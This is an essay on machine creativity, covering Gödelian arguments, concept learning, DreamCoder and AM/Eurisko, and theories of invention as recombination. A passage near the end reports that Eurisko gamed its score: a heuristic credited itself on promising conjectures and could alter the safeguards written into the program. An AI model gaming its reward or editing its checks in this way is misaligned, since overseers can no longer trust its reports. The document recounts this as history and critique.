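In a 1951 lecture, Gödel claimed only that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, at least in mathematics, or some mathematical problems of a certain type are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas thinks Gödel rejected the second possibility, but the theorem does not rule it out.

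### Repeating the step

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we can find a Gödel sentence mechanically once we have a description of the system. A machine could therefore keep adding Gödel sentences to its own axioms. Lucas discusses such a machine and answers, correctly, that it still corresponds to a single formal system, which has a Gödel sentence that the machine never adds. But someone could build another machine that adds that one as well. Turing studied where this leads in 1939, in his work on "ordinal logics". Here is one such sequence, in which each step adds a statement of consistency:

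| Stage | What the system contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | The usual axioms of arithmetic |
| 1 | Stage 0 and "stage 0 is consistent" |
| 2 | Stage 1 and "stage 1 is consistent" |
| ω | Everything in stages 0, 1, 2 and so on |
| ω + 1 | Stage ω and "stage ω is consistent" |
| ω + ω | Everything in stages ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on |

The symbol ω (omega) stands for the first stage after all the finite ones. It is an ordinal, a type of number that lets us keep counting past infinity.

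Going from one stage to the next is easy. Stages such as ω are harder because they have infinitely many predecessors, and we need a finite rule that generates all those predecessors before we can write down "stage ω is consistent". The rule for ω is simple, but the rules for later stages become more and more complicated. Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene proved that no single program can list correct rules for all the stages that have them.

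Hofstadter's reply to Lucas in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* relies on the result that no single procedure can name every stage in the process of adding Gödel sentences, so every machine that adds them misses some. But people have no such procedure either, and Hofstadter thinks that anyone who tried to continue would eventually reach a stage too complicated to grasp. Lucas's argument requires that people can go past every stage that any machine can reach, and he gives no evidence that they can.

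Hofstadter also argues against Lucas using a sentence that C. H. Whiteley proposed in 1962: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. If he doesn't assert it, it may well be true, and other people can say so, but that doesn't show that their minds are of a different kind from his.

Turing's results also show how easily such a sequence can seem to produce insight. Take any true statement of the form "no number has property P", where a computer can check each number for P. Turing proved that the statement has a proof at stage ω + 1 if we choose a suitable rule for stage ω. The rule generates stages 0, 1, 2 and so on in the usual way unless a number with property P turns up. If one did, the rule would add the statement "stage ω is consistent" to stage ω's own axioms, which would make that stage inconsistent. The consistency of stage ω therefore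 implies that no number has property P. But to know that the rule is correct, we must already know that no number has the property.

In 1962 Solomon Feferman studied similar sequences, or "progressions", in which each step adds something stronger than consistency. He showed that, with suitably chosen rules, every truth of arithmetic appears at some stage. Again, however, no program can always identify the suitable rules. If people could, they would surpass every machine, but neither Turing's theorem nor Feferman's gives any reason to think they can.

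### Post's creative sets

Emil Post, who devised formal systems like the MIU system, found a particularly simple form of Gödel's result. He introduced what he called "creative sets" for this purpose in 1944, according to *An Effective Procedure for Computing "Uncomputable" Functions* (2013).

Suppose we number all the programs that print lists of numbers. Some eventually print their own number, and others never do. Suppose also that program 12 is meant to list programs that never print their own number, so that printing 57 means "program 57 never prints 57", and that its list is sound, meaning that everything on it is true. If program 12 printed 12, its list would include "program 12 never prints 12", which would be false. So program 12 never prints 12, and that truth is missing from its list.

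The same reasoning works for any program that prints a sound list of this kind, and the program's own number gives us a truth missing from the list. Logicians call a set *productive* if some computable function, given any program that lists only members of the set, finds a member that the program misses. The programs that never print their own number form a productive set, as do the truths of arithmetic. A set is *creative* if a program can list it completely but everything outside it forms a productive set. The programs that do print their own number form a creative set, because we can run all programs side by side and list each one that does.

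Post concluded that mathematical thinking is "essentially creative". He was right that no fixed program can list all mathematical truths without including falsehoods. But the example also counts against Lucas, because the function that finds the missing truth only returns the number we gave it. One fixed program can therefore step outside every sound list, including lists produced by far more complicated programs.

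The method works only if the list is sound. If program 12 printed every number, the function would still return 12, and "program 12 never prints 12" would be false. No program can decide in every case whether a list is sound, and people have no known way to do so either. Most of the insight Lucas attributes to the mind would have to lie in judging which systems to trust, not in constructing the next truth.

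### Ammon's creative machines

Lucas used such reasoning to argue that minds are not machines, but Ammon (2010), in *Informal Concepts in Machines*, used it to argue that machines can be creative. His argument is about computable functions that give a value for every whole number. Given a program that lists such functions, *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃ and so on, we can define a new one by

*g*(*n*) = *f*ₙ(*n*) + 1.

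This is the diagonal procedure from Keller's table of questions, with numbers in place of yes-or-no answers, so the new function is not on the list. Ammon's example begins with constant functions, where *f*₁ is always 1, *f*₂ is always 2, and so on. The new function has the values 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on. If we put it at the front of the list and repeat the procedure, we get another new function, with the values 3, 2, 3, 4 and so on.

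Ammon proves that no Turing machine generates all the functions that a machine could produce by applying this procedure to whatever lists it receives. He calls a machine "creative" if it can go beyond the limits of any given Turing machine in this sense. The theorem is correct, but his definition is a poor test of creativity. A program that merely copies its input would pass. If we could give it any computable function of the right kind, its outputs would be as varied as its inputs, and no Turing machine could generate them all.

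Ammon also argues that his version avoids Putnam's objection to Lucas, because we can easily list functions that always give a value, such as the constant functions. That is true of simple lists, but if a machine applies the procedure to every function it believes always gives a value, all of those beliefs have to be correct. If the fifth function runs forever when given 5, then *g*(5) has no value. Ammon expects a creative machine to rely on fallible reasoning and revise its beliefs, so he cannot assume that every function on its list always gives a value.

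In his later paper, Ammon explains the limit by saying that a program cannot apply such a procedure to its own number. This is not quite right, because Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program compute its own number. Program 12 can print 12, but its list would then be unsound.

Ammon concedes that his results do not change which functions are computable, and that a creative machine's state and input fully determine what it does next. He also offers a more ambitious hypothesis, that a machine could start from a programming language and revise all its other knowledge through experience. His theorems do not show that such a machine would produce anything more interesting than another function missing from a list.

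### Rickles on knowing the whole

Lucas also appeals to self-consciousness. He argues that a conscious being can consider itself and remain the same being, whereas a machine needs an extra part to take its own performance into account and so becomes a different machine. Rickles denies this. According to his "no-jootsing theorem", nobody can step outside a whole that includes them and know it completely.

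Rickles argues that knowing is a relation, so it requires a separation between the knower and what is known. If I try to know everything, myself included, the part of me that does the knowing is left out. I can then try to know that part too, but this requires a new standpoint, which is also left out. Rickles compares the self to an eye, which can see its reflection but never itself. He thinks the limit would apply even to God.

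This depends on a philosophical view of knowledge, so it is not a theorem in the way Gödel's is. If complete knowledge only meant having a complete description, Kleene's theorem would provide counterexamples, since a program can obtain its own entire text, including the part that obtains it. Rickles could reply that having a description of oneself is not knowing oneself. His conclusion would then concern conscious experience and have little bearing on whether a machine can analyse and change its own rules. If he is right, though, people cannot take the complete view of themselves that Lucas attributes to them.

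Rickles still thinks people have an advantage over AI. Even someone who cannot get outside the whole can reinterpret it, as when a person sees a new constellation in a few scattered points. He calls this "weak-jootsing" and contrasts it with the Numa-Rete, an early device at the University of Illinois that counted shapes. The device might count only the four-sided ones, or count in threes, but people would have to decide which results were right. The contrast holds for the Numa-Rete, but neither it nor his theorem shows that no machine could find a new way of grouping its inputs.

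## Whether a system can form concepts it did not start with

Finding a new way to group things is one way to form a new concept. According to premise 3 of the argument from abstraction, nothing working inside a fixed formal system can do this unless the system already contains the concept. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended a similar claim about all learners, including people.

### Fodor's argument

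*The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) discusses three versions of Fodor's argument. The 1975 version goes roughly as follows.

1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about it and testing them against experience.
2. A learner can form a hypothesis only by expressing it in concepts the learner already has.
3. So anyone who reaches the right hypothesis could already express the concept.
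4. So learning cannot increase what a learner is able to express.

Suppose a psychologist shows you some shapes, calling some of them "daxes", and you work out that a dax is anything small or red. You already had the concepts "small", "red" and "or", so you could have combined them before the experiment. You have learned only that "dax" means this combination. *nativism rationalism and empiricism* (2014), a post on a linguistics blog, quotes Fodor as saying that theories of learning "tell you how beliefs are fixed by experiences", not how people acquire concepts. The difficulty is greater for a primitive, a concept that the learner does not define in terms of others. The learner could not form a hypothesis containing it without already having it.

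The same difficulty seems to apply to machines of every kind. Rule and Piantadosi point out that no program written in Python enables the language to express something it could not express before. Training a neural network changes its weights, but the range of possible weights is set before training begins.

In 1981 Fodor concluded that people do not learn most of the concepts that single words express, because nearly all attempts to define those words in simpler terms have failed. Even the concept "carburettor" would then be innate, in the sense that experience can only activate it, though Fodor added, "I am not convinced myself." If he was right, Riemann was born with everything he needed to express the concept of curved space. Premise 3 would then describe a limit that people share with machines, so it could not explain why people would be creative in a way that machines are not.

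The defender of premise 3 therefore needs an exception for people, and Fodor suggested one in 2008. He proposed that people learn a rough stereotype of dogs, for example, and the brain then produces the concept without any reasoning, as "a kind of thing that our sort of brain tissue just does". This does not help the argument from abstraction much, because according to premise 1 people see a system's rules and rethink them, while on Fodor's account the concept arrives without any thinking. Fodor also said very little about how the process works, so he gave no reason to believe that a machine could not have a similar one.

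### Learning to count

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey thinks children do gain the power to express new things, and that learning to count is an example. *Absence perception and the philosophy of zero* outlines her account. Children first learn "one, two, three, four" as a meaningless list. At about two and a half, they hand over one fish when an adult asks for one, but several when the adult asks for any other number. Later they match the first four words to collections whose size they can see at a glance. Finally they infer that each further word on the list stands for one more thing than the word before it. Carey calls this process of giving meaning to placeholder words "bootstrapping".

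Carey (2014) claims that this meets Fodor's challenge to show how learning could increase expressive power. The philosopher Georges Rey disagrees because he thinks children who can draw that final inference could already express the concept of a whole number, and counting only activates it. *Origins of numbers* questions whether the idea of "one more" explains how people reach the concepts of zero, −2 or ½.

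Rey's objection is hard to answer on Fodor's terms, because whatever a child ends up thinking, we can always say the child had the capacity to think it. But Rey also grants that bootstrapping may increase what he calls "functioning psychological expressive power", which is roughly what the child can actually think with. This seems to be the kind of power that matters for a theory of creativity, since we admire Riemann for actually thinking of curved space rather than just for having the capacity to.

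### What a learner can express and what it can reach

Rule and Piantadosi agree with Fodor that learning does not increase what people can express in principle, but for a different reason. A universal computer can already express every possible computation, so learning a new concept cannot extend its range. They argue that human minds are also universal. A defender of premise 3 may reject the claim about minds, but the point about computers does not depend on it. So if "contain" covers whatever a system could express in principle, premise 3 is true of computers but does not rule out any concept that a computation could produce.

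A system with limited time and memory, however, can become able to form concepts that it could not form at first. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once, so it cannot form a concept that takes six. If it gives a name to each of two groups of three symbols, it can combine the two names to form the six-symbol concept.

People seem to benefit from such intermediate steps. Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023), in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, showed people "magic eggs" that changed the length of a stick. The rule was to multiply the stick's length by the number of stripes on the egg and then subtract the number of spots. Two of the groups saw the same six examples in different orders. One group began with three examples that depended only on the stripes, and 38% of them went on to state the full rule. The other group saw those three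 examples last, and only 6% stated it. Many in that group began with complicated guesses, then kept them or made them even more complicated. Everyone presumably knew how to multiply and subtract, so both groups could have expressed the rule from the beginning, but the first group had a chance to learn the multiplication part before they had to work out the rest.

### When a new primitive is worth having

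Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, make the idea of reach exact. They consider a learner with a language, a family of tasks and a search budget, which limits how much searching it can do. They call a new primitive "generative" if it meets two conditions:

- **Saving:** the length of the primitive's definition, plus the total length of the solutions in the new language, is less than the total length of the solutions in the old one.
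- **Reach:** the learner can now solve at least one task within its budget that it could not solve before.

Under the saving condition, abstraction is a form of compression. A concept is worth defining if it shortens other descriptions by more than the length of its own definition. "Number" meets this condition because it applies to any collection of things, whereas a name for one particular heap of apples would probably never save as much as its definition adds.

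In a small invented example, a robot has two commands, F (go forward one block) and R (turn right). To turn left, it has to turn right three times. The learner looks for a program for a given route by trying every possible program, shortest first, up to a million programs. Now we add the command L, defined as RRR. The definition takes 4 symbols, one for the name and three for what it stands for.

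| Route | Length without L | Length with L |
|---|---|---|
| One left turn (FRRRF or FLF) | 5 | 3 |
| A staircase: left, right, left | 11 | 7 |
| Once anticlockwise round a block | 13 | 7 |
| One and a half times anticlockwise round a block | 21 | 11 |

The first three routes take 29 symbols without L and 17 with it, or 21 including L's definition, so L is worth defining. A command for the whole staircase would take 12 symbols to define and save only 10, so it would be worth defining only if the robot needed the same staircase again.

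L also lets the learner find the last route, by shortening its program from 21 symbols to 11. With two commands, there are 524,286 programs of up to 18 symbols and more than a million of up to 19, so the learner never gets to the 21-symbol program. With three commands, there are 797,160 programs of up to 12 symbols, so it is certain to find the 11-symbol one.

But adding the command L also gives the learner more programs to search at each length. Going straight ahead for 15 blocks takes 15 symbols with or without L, yet the learner can no longer find that program once it has L. A new concept can therefore prevent a learner from finding some solutions it could find before, unless it also gets better at predicting which concepts a task needs.

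Cao and Yang's saving condition has a flaw when taken literally. They count the length of an unsolved task as infinite, so if the family includes the last route, the total without L is infinite. L would then meet the condition even if its definition were a million symbols long. It makes more sense to compare the totals only for tasks that the learner can solve both with and without L, as in the example.

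L is an abbreviation, since it doesn't let the robot drive anywhere new, and a defender of premise 3 could argue that it is therefore not a new concept. But "prime number" is an abbreviation in the same sense, and number theory would be unmanageable without it. Lemmas, the intermediate results that mathematicians prove on the way to a theorem, are similar. Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that any proof in pure logic that uses lemmas can be rewritten without them, but the new proof may be far too long for anyone to write down. If abbreviations don't count as new concepts, people have formed far fewer concepts than we normally suppose.

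### AM and Eurisko

In the robot example, a person added L, but in the 1970s Douglas Lenat's program AM appeared to find new concepts for itself. Lenat reports in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that AM began with about a hundred concepts from elementary set theory and 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for exploring them. Within an hour it had rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts, including the natural numbers. On the way to numbers, AM looked for pairs of equal sets and found very few, so it used a heuristic to try a looser condition, which produced "has the same length as".

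Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), an article about AM's successor, explains why AM had worked so well. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program. The program for "set of sets" checked that something was a set and that each of its members was too. By replacing "set" with "list", AM got a program for a more general concept. Such small changes often produced something meaningful because Lisp has close ties to mathematics. Lenat writes that AM was really exploring the space of small Lisp programs, which makes its success look "much more like a fluke". As AM built new concepts out of old ones, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and random changes to such long definitions rarely produced anything useful.

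In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown conclude that representation is crucial to forming theories, and ask where the meaning of a program's discoveries lies. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that AM's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. That obscurity makes it hard to say how much credit the program deserves. Some of the credit surely belongs to the people who designed Lisp, though mathematicians also rely on other people's notation. The more serious problem is that AM could not improve its notation when that notation stopped working.

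Eurisko was meant to find new heuristics as well as new concepts. At first it failed, because each heuristic consisted of two large chunks of code, some more than a page long. Lenat looked for code that many heuristics had in common and separated it out, which cut the average piece from 60 lines to 3. Small changes then began to produce useful heuristics. This is abstraction as compression, though people did much of it. Eurisko also defined new categories of information itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

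Eurisko's best-known success was in a game where players design fleets of spaceships. Most entrants in a tournament had about 20 large ships, but Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them small and heavily armoured, and it won. Before the tournament, Lenat looked through the program's results each morning, deleted heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program about 40%.

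### DreamCoder

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that rewrites its own vocabulary without such help. It learns to solve tasks by writing short programs, repeating three phases.

1. **Waking.** DreamCoder gets a set of tasks, each with a few examples of what the answer should look like. It tries programs built from the functions in its library, beginning with those that a neural network rates as most likely.
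2. **Abstraction.** It looks for parts that its successful programs have in common and adds a part to the library if doing so shortens the library and the programs taken together.
3. **Dreaming.** It makes up new tasks by combining library functions at random, solves them, and trains the neural network on these solutions and on those it found while awake.

The abstraction phase often has to rewrite programs before their common part becomes visible. Suppose that one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts 1 from every number. Each deals with the first number, then does the same to the rest until nothing is left. When we take out the doubling and the subtracting, what remains is "do this to every item", a function that programmers call *map*. DreamCoder found it from two such programs, although there were about 10¹⁴ ways of rewriting them to consider. (It used a compact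 way of storing all the versions at once.)

A larger library makes solutions shorter but gives the program more choices at each step, as the robot's extra command did. The dreaming phase deals with this problem through the neural network, which narrows the choices down.

Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder on several kinds of task, in one of which it learned to process lists of numbers. It first built a function that picks out the items meeting some condition, then used that to build one that finds the largest number in a list, and used that to build one that finds the *n*th largest. It could then sort a list by finding the largest number, the second largest and so on. The sorting program uses five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in less than ten minutes. Written with only the original functions, the program would need 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it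 by brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years.

| Kind of task | What DreamCoder started with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 108 text-editing problems from a competition | General functions for handling lists | Solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards |
| 60 physical laws and mathematical identities | Arithmetic and a few list functions | Learned 93%, after building functions for vectors |
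| 20 basic programming exercises | A few operations from 1959 Lisp | Solved all 20 and rebuilt *map* and other standard functions |

These results refute premise 3 if a system counts as containing only the concepts that someone wrote into it. Nobody gave DreamCoder *map* before it did the programming exercises, or the vector functions before it learned the physical laws. The results also fit Fodor's 1981 suggestion that a learner might at first have a complex concept only as a hypothesis, and be able to use it in other thinking only after testing it. DreamCoder first tries a combination of functions only as a candidate solution to one task, and once the combination is in the library, every later program can use it.

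People still did much of the work, especially in choosing the tasks. In the physics test, each task consisted of numerical examples that obeyed one known law, so someone had already decided which quantities belonged together, whereas Newton had to work that out himself. DreamCoder's designers also chose the standard for judging every new function, which was how much it compressed solutions.

### The vocabulary gap

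Newer systems have changed other parts of this process. AlphaEvolve (2025) improves programs by generating variants and keeping those that an automatic evaluator scores highly. In Cao and Yang's view, its basic vocabulary remains fixed. EvoX (2026) also changes its own search strategy. The Darwin Gödel Machine and similar agents rewrite their own code and use test results to check whether a change helped. Cao and Yang say that none of these self-rewriting agents is specifically designed to invent new concepts.

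Cao and Yang call this shortcoming the "vocabulary gap". Current AI models have plenty of concepts, but they got them from human writing and seldom decide for themselves that they need another. Cao and Yang imagine a model that has never met any mathematics and sees pictures of five apples, seven chairs and three people. They say no current system in that position would come up with the concept of number and keep it for later use. They accept that DreamCoder invents concepts, but only within formal languages and for tasks that people supply.

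This test is hard to apply to a model trained on ordinary text, because that text already contains numbers. Children do not pass the test unaided. According to Carey, adults teach them the list of number words before they work out what the words mean. The first people to develop number concepts had no such list, but they had many generations to do it. A fair comparison would give a group of AI agents a long time, a shared memory and problems that number concepts would help them solve.

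A stronger reply uses Cao and Yang's own definition. Suppose an AI agent writes a function, saves it in a file and calls it in later tasks. The function meets both conditions of the definition if it shortens the solutions to those tasks by more than the function itself adds, and lets the agent finish something it could not otherwise finish within its budget. The same is true of a definition or lemma that an agent states in a proof-checking language such as Lean and reuses in later proofs. Cao and Yang object that an idea a model has during a conversation is lost when the conversation ends. This is a good objection to a model without memory, but not to an agent that can save files.

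The reply does not show that agents often do this well, or that they notice when their existing concepts are inadequate. Cao and Yang suggest a useful test, which is to remove a concept from an agent's store and see whether its performance gets worse. They report no such experiment, so their claim about current systems is largely a judgement. The claim also does not extend to what machines can do in principle. They recommend training models on examples of how people invented concepts and giving models lasting stores of their own concepts, which would be pointless if premise 3 ruled out success.

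### The verifier gap

A system that invents concepts also has to decide which to keep. Cao and Yang argue that current AI does best where a verifier, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, can check a result quickly. Testing a new drug may take years, but people at least know what would count as success. Cao and Yang think a new concept can pose a deeper problem, because its value may depend on questions that nobody can ask until they have the concept. No test could have measured the full value of "entropy" or "gene" when scientists first introduced them. Cao and Yang call this the "verifier gap".

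However, a fixed verifier can reward a new concept if an old question requires it. In the MU puzzle, dividing the number of I's by 3 settles the question. A proof checker accepts a valid proof whether its concepts are old or new, so a system trying to prove a famous conjecture can be rewarded for inventing whatever concepts help, and some AI proofs do contain new constructions. Much of what mathematicians value began this way. For example, mathematicians accepted complex numbers partly because they helped solve equations about ordinary numbers.

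This reply doesn't cover concepts whose main value is that they raise new questions, but people have no reliable test for those either. Cao and Yang say that human science manages without one because many researchers follow their curiosity, and others find out later which ideas were useful. A large group of AI agents could also keep ideas that have no immediate use, but they would still need a provisional way to choose among them, such as how much an idea compresses what they already know.

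Letting a system change its own standards creates a further problem, which appeared early in Eurisko. One of its first new heuristics quickly reached almost the highest possible score, which puzzled Lenat until he found that the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a promising conjecture. Such tricks were hard to prevent because the heuristics could alter any safeguard he wrote into the program, so he eventually put some of the code where Eurisko could not change it. That protected the scores but fixed part of the standard in advance, and Cao and Yang think a fully open-ended system must be able to revise its standards. Among recent systems, they single out the Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) as a partial exception to the verifier gap because its evaluator changes along with the agents it evaluates. A changing evaluator may improve, but it may also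 come to reward the wrong things, so someone still has to check it against results from outside the system.

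## Creativity as recombination

DreamCoder built its new functions out of old ones, and several philosophers and psychologists think people form new ideas the same way. If they are right, the highest human creativity consists in recombination, and premise 1 of the argument from abstraction is wrong about it. It would then be strange if machines could not have it, since computers are good at rearranging things.

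### Hume's four operations

The philosopher David Hume gave the classic statement of this view in 1748. He wrote that thought, though it seems unlimited, can only compound, transpose, augment or diminish what the senses and experience provide. To imagine a golden mountain, we join the ideas of gold and a mountain. To form the idea of God, we take the goodness and wisdom we find in our own minds and augment them without limit. Hume's first argument was that whenever we analyse an idea, we find that it consists of simple ideas copied from earlier sensations or feelings. He challenged anyone who disagreed to produce a counterexample. His second argument was that people who lack a sense also lack the ideas that go with it, so someone blind from birth has no idea of colour.

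Hume then gave a counterexample himself. Suppose someone has seen every shade of blue except one. If we lay out the other shades from darkest to lightest, this person will notice a gap, and Hume thought they could probably imagine the missing shade. He considered the case too unusual to affect his general rule.

It matters more than he allowed, because whether it is an exception depends on what the parts are. Hume treated each shade as a simple idea, with no parts to rearrange. But a computer can store a shade as three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue. If the neighbouring shades are (0, 0, 200) and (0, 0, 220), it can average them to get (0, 0, 210). So the missing shade is a combination of old material for a system that stores colours as numbers, but not for one that stores them only as separate items. (In neither case does anyone need a new dimension, as in Ord's hyperpolation.)

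### Colliding ideas

In *L'Invention Mathématique* (1908), the mathematician Henri Poincaré described a discovery that sounds like recombination. For fifteen days he had been trying to prove that functions of a certain kind could not exist. One evening he drank black coffee and couldn't sleep. "Ideas rose in crowds; I felt them collide until pairs interlocked," he wrote. By morning he had established that some of these functions, which he called Fuchsian functions, do exist. They resemble the sine function, which keeps its value when we add 2π to its input, but they keep theirs under a more complicated family of transformations.

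But Poincaré denied that creation consists in making new combinations, saying that anyone can do that and most of the results are of no interest. He thought the combinations worth making reveal an "unsuspected kinship" between known facts that people wrongly think are unrelated. Soon after his sleepless night, as he stepped onto an omnibus, he realised that the transformations he had used to define Fuchsian functions were identical with those of non-Euclidean geometry. On a later walk by the sea, he saw that the same was true of some transformations from a problem in arithmetic. "Recombination" describes this badly, because he had recognised a higher-level abstraction, a structure that all three subjects share.

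Poincaré also thought that no machine could do this work, because the rules for choosing among combinations are so delicate that people can feel them but hardly state them. This reason is weak now that machines learn many skills nobody has put into words. His own theory also leaves much of the work to an automatic process. He suggested that the unconscious mind blindly combines ideas selected by earlier conscious work, and that only the combinations that appeal to a mathematician's sense of beauty become conscious. His account rests on one man's memories of events more than 25 years earlier, so it is better evidence of what discovery felt like than of how it happened.

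In *The Act of Creation* (1964), the writer Arthur Koestler described combination more specifically as "bisociation", which means connecting two skills or ways of thinking that people normally keep apart, each with its own fixed rules. His simplest examples are jokes. In one, some gaolers are playing cards with a convict, discover that he is cheating and kick him out of gaol. The joke combines the rule that offenders are locked up with the rule that cheats are thrown out.

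Koestler's account of the printing press, which draws on letters he thought sounded authentic, has the same pattern. Gutenberg knew that people printed pictures by laying damp paper on an inked wooden block and rubbing the back. Coin punches and seals gave him the idea of casting letters in metal, but rubbing would not print them clearly. Then he watched a wine press at the harvest and realised that it could supply the pressure. To combine the press with the seal, he had to ignore the grapes and the juice and think of the press simply as a source of strong, steady pressure. This was a modest abstraction, and without it he would have had nothing to combine.

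Combining astronomy with physics led Kepler to change a rule of astronomy. Astronomers before him described the planets' paths using perfect circles and did not ask what physical forces moved them. Kepler brought physics into astronomy because he believed that the sun exerted a force on the planets. After years of calculation, his theory of Mars disagreed with some observations by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the apparent width of the moon. He gave up the circle, and he had a physical reason to expect a different curve. In Boden's terms, he was combining and transforming at once. Koestler says that creative acts bring to light axioms that people had taken for granted, so his theory includes much of what premise 1 describes.

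### Conceptual blending

The cognitive scientists Fauconnier and Turner have been developing a theory of "conceptual blending" since 1993. Its basic form has four "mental spaces", small packets of ideas that people put together as they think. Two are inputs. A "generic space" contains the structure that the inputs share, and the "blend" contains selected parts of each input.

One of their examples is a riddle from Koestler's book. A monk climbs a mountain from dawn to sunset, stays at the top for several days, and then walks down the same path from dawn to sunset. Is there a place on the path that he occupies at the same time of day on both journeys? The answer becomes obvious if we imagine both journeys on the same day, with one monk going up and another coming down, because the two have to meet somewhere. Neither journey contains a meeting, so the blend has a feature that both inputs lack.

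Complex numbers show how blending can help us understand the rules of a subject. One input is ordinary numbers, which we can multiply but whose only directions are forwards and backwards. The other is the plane, whose points have distances and angles but which we cannot multiply. In the blend, each number is a point, and to multiply two numbers we multiply their distances from zero and add their angles. The number *i* is at distance 1 and an angle of 90°. Multiplying it by itself gives distance 1 and an angle of 180°, which is −1. Mathematicians had been calculating with *i* long before they thought of it this way, so the blend made sense of the rule that *i*² = −1 but did not produce it.

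The psychologist Raymond Gibbs complained that blending is a framework, with no single hypothesis that an experiment could test. That seems fair, and the theory also does not explain where the inputs come from. But the generic space, which holds the structure that the inputs share, is the important part for premise 1. Gentner's theory of analogy describes how people find such shared structure, so blending includes abstraction as a step. Of these theories, Hume's comes closest to rivaling premise 1, because it has no such step.

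### Two centuries of patents

In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014), Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues looked for recombination in US patent records from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners describe what is new in an invention by giving it one or more codes from a list of about 161,000. The code 505/160, for example, covers the use of certain superconductors for measuring or testing. Youn and colleagues counted the patents, the different codes in use and the different combinations of codes.

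Youn and colleagues found that 77% of patents had at least two technology codes. Nearly half had only one in the nineteenth century, but that share has fallen to about 12%. About 60% of new patents introduced a combination of codes that no earlier patent had, and this rate stayed roughly constant for two centuries, while new codes became much rarer after about 1870. They conclude that combining existing technologies drives invention almost entirely, and that new building blocks play a minimal role once the system is mature.

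The codes can show which kinds of known technology inventors combine, but they are a poor guide to whether an invention needed a new idea. An invention must be new and non-obvious to get a patent, so even the 40% that reused an old combination had something new about them that the codes were too coarse to capture. The codes can also miss larger novelties. Youn and colleagues describe the laser in terms of reflective cavities, pure materials and light of specific wavelengths. This leaves out stimulated emission, which Einstein proposed in 1917 and which is the physical idea that gives inventors a reason to combine those parts.

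The decline in new codes is also hard to interpret. When examiners introduce a code, they add it to earlier patents that fit. A concept that examiners first recognised in 1950 may therefore appear in the data on a patent from 1860, and a new concept in a recent patent may not have a code yet. Both effects make it look as if most of the building blocks existed early on.

The study does support Poincaré's point about choice. The 161,000 codes can form about 13 billion pairs, without counting larger combinations, but the United States had granted fewer than ten million patents by 2010. Inventors also reuse some combinations far more often than they would if they chose at random.

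### Unusual pairs of references

Uzzi (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, applied a similar idea to 17.9 million scientific papers. If a paper cites two journals that other papers rarely cite together, it may be combining knowledge from distant fields. To find rare pairs, the study compared the actual citations with versions in which a computer had shuffled which papers cited which, while keeping the number of citations each paper gave and received the same. A pair of journals scored positive if it occurred more often in the actual citations than in the shuffled versions, and negative if it occurred less often.

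Every paper has many such pairs. A paper counted as highly conventional if its median score was in the top half of all papers' medians. It counted as containing novelty if the lowest tenth of its scores were below zero. A "hit" was a paper among the 5% most cited after eight years.

| Typical pairs | Some unusual pairs? | Hits per 100 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional | Yes | 9.11 |
| Highly conventional | No | 5.82 |
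| Less conventional | Yes | 5.33 |
| Less conventional | No | 2.05 |

The most successful papers therefore tended to add a few unusual combinations to very familiar material. The pattern held in most fields and decades. Papers with three or more authors were also more likely to contain an unusual pair than single-author papers (49.7% versus 36.1%), perhaps because each author brings different knowledge.

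But the journals a paper cites don't reliably show which ideas it combines. An author can cite a distant field in passing, or propose a radically new concept while citing only the usual journals. Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity cited nothing, so this method could not have scored it. Authors may also present their work conventionally to win readers over. Uzzi mentions that Newton used calculus to develop his theory of gravity but presented it in traditional geometry. Highly cited papers are also not necessarily highly creative.

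Neither study tests premise 1, which is about the highest creativity. A defender of the premise can agree that most inventors and scientists recombine what they know and still say that a few people have done something else.

### The span of ideas

Heninger's essay *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas* turns this into an argument against machine creativity. He takes "span" from the mathematics of vectors, where the span of some vectors is everything we can get by multiplying them by numbers and adding the results. By analogy, the span of a set of ideas is every possible recombination of those ideas or their parts.

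1. At one time there were no thoughts in the world, and now there are many, so living things must have enlarged the span of ideas.
2. Each layer of a neural network combines the outputs of the layer before and passes the result through a simple function.
3. So whatever a network produces is a recombination of its architecture, its training data, its current input and perhaps some random numbers.
4. So people can enlarge the span of ideas, and neural networks cannot.

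Heninger admits that he doesn't know how brains do this, and he thinks an AI limited to recombination could still be very dangerous. To his credit, he also makes predictions. He would be surprised if any of the following happened by 2050.

| What the AI learns from | What it then invents |
|---|---|
| A single human language | A new language |
| Images paired with words | Grammar |
| Images without any text | Writing |
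| Photographs and naturalistic art | Cubism |
| Data, using classical theories of physics | Quantum mechanics |
| Proofs in Euclidean geometry | Hyperbolic geometry |

These experiments would be interesting, but somebody would have to train new models without the six inventions in their data. Today's large models have read about all six, so nothing they do with them would be evidence either way. The experiments would also need a fair standard for failure. People studied Euclid for about two thousand years before Bolyai and Lobachevsky published hyperbolic geometry, and most painters who knew only naturalistic art never came close to inventing cubism.

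### Whether ideas behave like vectors

Heninger says that ideas might not form a vector space, but he thinks the analogy works well enough. It quickly breaks down, because adding vectors in a different order gives the same result, whereas "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" combine the same ideas into different thoughts. It is also unclear what multiplying an idea by −2 would mean.

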